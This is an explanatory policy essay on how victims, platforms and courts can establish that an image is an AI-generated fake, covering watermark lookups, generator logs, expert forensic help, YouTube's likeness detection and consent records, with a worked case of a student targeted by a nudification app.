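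The most serious risk is that people will falsely claim that genuine images are fake. Gregory testified that this was the most common kind of incident in WITNESS's work on alleged deepfakes. An official filmed taking a bribe could report the video as a fake, and the activist who posted it would have to defend it, perhaps by revealing who filmed it. The official may have lawyers and staff to file such complaints, which the activist lacks.

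Placing the burden on AI companies or the state also has drawbacks. Gregory notes that small companies and independent developers may lack the capacity to build watermarks, so strict requirements could leave the market to a few large firms. He also warns that governments have proposed deepfake laws that suppress dissent.

These objections are much stronger against a duty to remove pictures than against a duty to disclose evidence. A platform doesn't silence anyone by checking the original upload for a credential and telling both sides what it found. For intimate images, a short statement from the person depicted should be enough for quick removal, as it largely is under current US law. The uploader should have a right to contest the removal, and there should be a penalty for deliberate lies. For other pictures, it seems fairer to ask the complainant for something specific first, such as the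 source photograph or a dentist's record, and then ask the uploader where the picture came from. The draft federal evidence rule divides the work similarly. The picture could stay up while both sides respond, perhaps marked as disputed. In a criminal case, the prosecution should keep the whole burden of proof.

### One lookup for every generator

A single lookup would save the teacher from guessing which company's checker to try. In October 2026, Google opened the nearest thing to one, a website that checks for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that it will later check for Apple's marks too. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, quotes the site's statement that it "is not a general AI detector". The site deletes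 the uploaded file after returning a result but keeps a record of it for 24 hours.

Europe may get a wider version soon. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code on AI transparency must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the routes they can take:

- a standard connection that passes one query to the right detector;
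- a publicly readable "signpost" in the image that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector that a group of companies runs;
- another method that works about as well.

The choice matters for intimate images because it affects how many organisations receive the picture. A forwarding service sends it to every company, while a signpost requires only one organisation to receive it. A lookup could protect privacy further by running the detectors in one place and deleting the picture immediately.

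As with forensic detectors, running more of them increases the chance of a false alarm. If a lookup ran 100 independent detectors, each wrong about one unmarked picture in 1,000, the chance that at least one would flag a given genuine photograph is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If each makes one error in a million, the chance falls to about 0.01%. A shared lookup therefore needs stricter thresholds than a single-company checker and should show which company's mark it found.

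A lookup supports the same claims as a single watermark check, and its coverage will remain incomplete. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the relevant section, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models. The list doesn't include xAI or Midjourney, and operators of nudification apps are unlikely to join.

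### Records of what each generator made

An AI company could keep a fingerprint of every picture it generates, or a fuller log with the prompt, the time and the account. If the teacher submitted the fake, the company could search for a match even if the watermark was gone. A match would help show that the image was fabricated, and a fuller log could also help show who made it and that someone had invented the event.

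Some companies probably hold such records for their own purposes, but the public has no general way to search them. Young and colleagues note that Chinese rules already require "deep synthesis" services to store logs. The first draft of the EU code required fingerprints or logs where necessary, but Freshfields reports that the final version made them optional.

One obstacle is false matches. Suppose two unrelated pictures have similar fingerprints once in every billion comparisons (an invented rate). A search of 100 billion pictures would then return about 100 false matches:

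expected false matches = pictures searched × chance of a match by accident

If the company had made those pictures at a steady rate over two years, and the teacher knew which week hers came from, a search of that week would return about one. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches. This review may require the company to keep thumbnails too, which would add to the storage cost and create a collection of people's private pictures.

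The records could also be misused. A government could use them to find whoever mocked a minister, and a stalker could use them to find a woman who had posted AI pictures of herself anonymously. Under the safest arrangement, the company would tell the person depicted only whether it made the picture, and would keep the account secret unless a court ordered disclosure. The court should first see some evidence of wrongdoing and, where possible, hear from the account holder. English courts can already order a company caught up in someone else's wrongdoing to identify that person, and American courts often require evidence before they identify an anonymous speaker. Companies should delete the records after a fixed period, except those that concern an unresolved complaint.

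### Expert access and free help

Experts can use some evidence that would be risky to show everyone, such as a watermark that leads to a record of a slightly different file, or a fingerprint that is only a possible match. Young and colleagues therefore suggest giving forensic investigators more access than the public. Attackers can learn from using a watermark detector repeatedly, as they can with a forensic detector, so companies would also need safeguards before opening watermark detectors to the public, such as several watermarks or separate keys. Google's new site offers some protection by banning bulk checks, limiting daily use and, for images, reporting only whether it found a mark.

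Developers can make detectors harder to fool by training them on examples of attacks. In Microsoft's experiments, attackers without inside knowledge of a detector succeeded 41% of the time before this training and 2% after. Young and colleagues expect such training to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers.

Parts of an expert service already exist. The EU code promises free and unlimited use of companies' detectors to police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations, among others. A victims' charity could therefore check pictures on people's behalf. But the promise doesn't clearly extend beyond the detectors to the weaker signals, and it doesn't pay for anyone's time. Gregory describes a gap in "detection equity", because the people who most need detection tools often can't get them.

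A public service could keep costs down by sorting cases first. At the earlier example's rate of £150 an hour, giving 10,000 people a one-hour opinion would cost £1.5 million. If an examiner could usefully take 1,000 of those cases further, spending ten more hours on each would bring the total to £3 million. Giving everyone ten hours would cost £15 million. Many cases, like the teacher's, would need little more than a careful comparison with a source photograph.

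Expert help mainly supports claims of fabrication, though an examiner might also find a genuine photograph that contradicts the supposed event. Staff would handle intimate pictures, so the service would need strict rules on access and deletion. The service would also have to help uploaders, because the activist with the bribery video needs an expert as much as the teacher does.

### Software that looks for a face

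To use any of these tools, a person must already know about the picture. YouTube's likeness detection addresses that problem for videos. As *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes, an adult with a YouTube channel submits a government ID and a short selfie video, and YouTube turns the face into a mathematical template. YouTube then scans each new upload once for altered or synthetic videos of that face and lists possible matches for the person to review. It doesn't scan older videos. TikTok was testing a similar tool in July, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

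A match proves none of the four claims by itself. But since August 2026 it can lead to a "likeness claim", which can block the video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on one of four grounds: the person gave explicit consent; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; nobody altered it or made it with AI; or the person doesn't appear in it. An "AI" label is no defence. This comes close to shifting the burden in practice, because the uploader has to address consent and fabrication. A claim doesn't count as a strike against the uploader's channel, so a mistaken claim does less harm.

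How fair this is depends on the reviews. Rijo (2026) points out in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that YouTube's announcement gave no timetable for reviews and didn't disclose how many disputes succeed. The announcement also said that the video's details page would show who filed the claim. A victim may not want the person harassing her to know that she complained, so it would be safer for a representative to file for her.

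People who enroll give up considerable privacy. YouTube keeps the template, the verification video and the person's full legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they turn the tool off. Biometric Update reports that experts worry Google's privacy policy could allow future misuse of people's biometrics, although YouTube says it never trains AI on the data it collects for likeness protection. People can separately agree to let YouTube use their templates to improve detection. Google says it doesn't store the faces of people who appear in scanned videos but haven't enrolled.

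A version that searched every platform for photographs would help the teacher more, but it would also be very useful to stalkers and secret police. At a minimum, it should verify people's identities before they search, let them search only for their own faces, and keep the results separate from any police database.

### A signed record of consent

If uploaders have to show consent, they need a way to record it. The person depicted could sign a statement that identifies the picture and says what others may do with it and when the permission ends. The uploader would show the statement if anyone complained. Studios can already attach something like this to a file, and YouTube's first ground for a dispute requires documented, verified permission. Ordinary people have no widely used system for recording consent.

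A consent record can show only that someone did consent. For holiday snaps or news photographs, a missing record is weak evidence that the person didn't consent, because people rarely sign anything when a friend or a journalist takes their picture. It is much stronger evidence for a realistic sexual fake, where it is reasonable to expect the uploader to have asked for consent.

Such a record could also be used against the person who signed it. An abusive partner might force a woman to sign, then cite her signature to keep the picture online. She should be able to withdraw permission, and the platform should still listen if she says someone coerced her. Storing the records centrally would create a list of people who appear in sexual images, so each person should keep their own copy and disclose it only when a dispute requires it.

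### A student and an unmarked app

Suppose a 16-year-old learns from a friend that a fake nude of her is on a social network and in a class group chat. A classmate made it from her school photograph with a nudification app that adds no watermark or credential. In a revised system, every platform would accept one short statement, and all the tools above would be available with their safeguards.

| Step | Present system | Revised system | Improvement |
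|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | A friend tells her | A friend tells her | None, if face matching stays closed to under-18s |
| Asking for removal | Separate forms, some of which ask whether the picture is real | One statement, which doesn't ask | Less work and less distress |
| Searching for a mark | Several checkers find nothing | One lookup finds nothing | Faster, but no more informative |
| Proving it is fake | The school has the original but can't safely show people the comparison | A free examiner compares the two in private | Large |
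| Finding the maker | Depends on witnesses, phones and any records police can get from the app | Courts can also get records quickly from app stores and payment firms | Some, if those firms are within reach |
| Removing private copies | Depends on the people who have them | The same | None |

An empty result could count against the person shown in the image, so it should include a list of the generators the lookup covers and a note that a fake from an app that doesn't mark its images would also produce an empty result.

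Free expert help makes the biggest difference. The school's photographer probably still has the full-size portrait, and the app may have left the face almost unchanged. An examiner with legal authority to handle the fake could compare it with the portrait, then tell the school in writing that somebody made the fake from that portrait. The girl's parents wouldn't have to pay, and nobody at school would have to look at the fake again.

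Output logs would help only if the app kept them and its operator obeyed a court order. CIR notes that paying users are easier to identify, so a payment may also lead to the classmate, although some services accept cryptocurrency. If the app was free and its operator is abroad, the investigation will probably depend on the classmate's phone and on what other pupils are willing to report.

In many countries a sexual image of a 16-year-old is illegal even if she agreed to it, so a consent system should refuse to record consent for such an image.

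Opening face matching to under-18s is a harder choice. It might alert some of them sooner to fakes on public platforms, but companies would then hold templates of children's faces. It still wouldn't find a fake in a group chat, where a student's classmates are most likely to see it, so the school would still have to stop it from spreading there.
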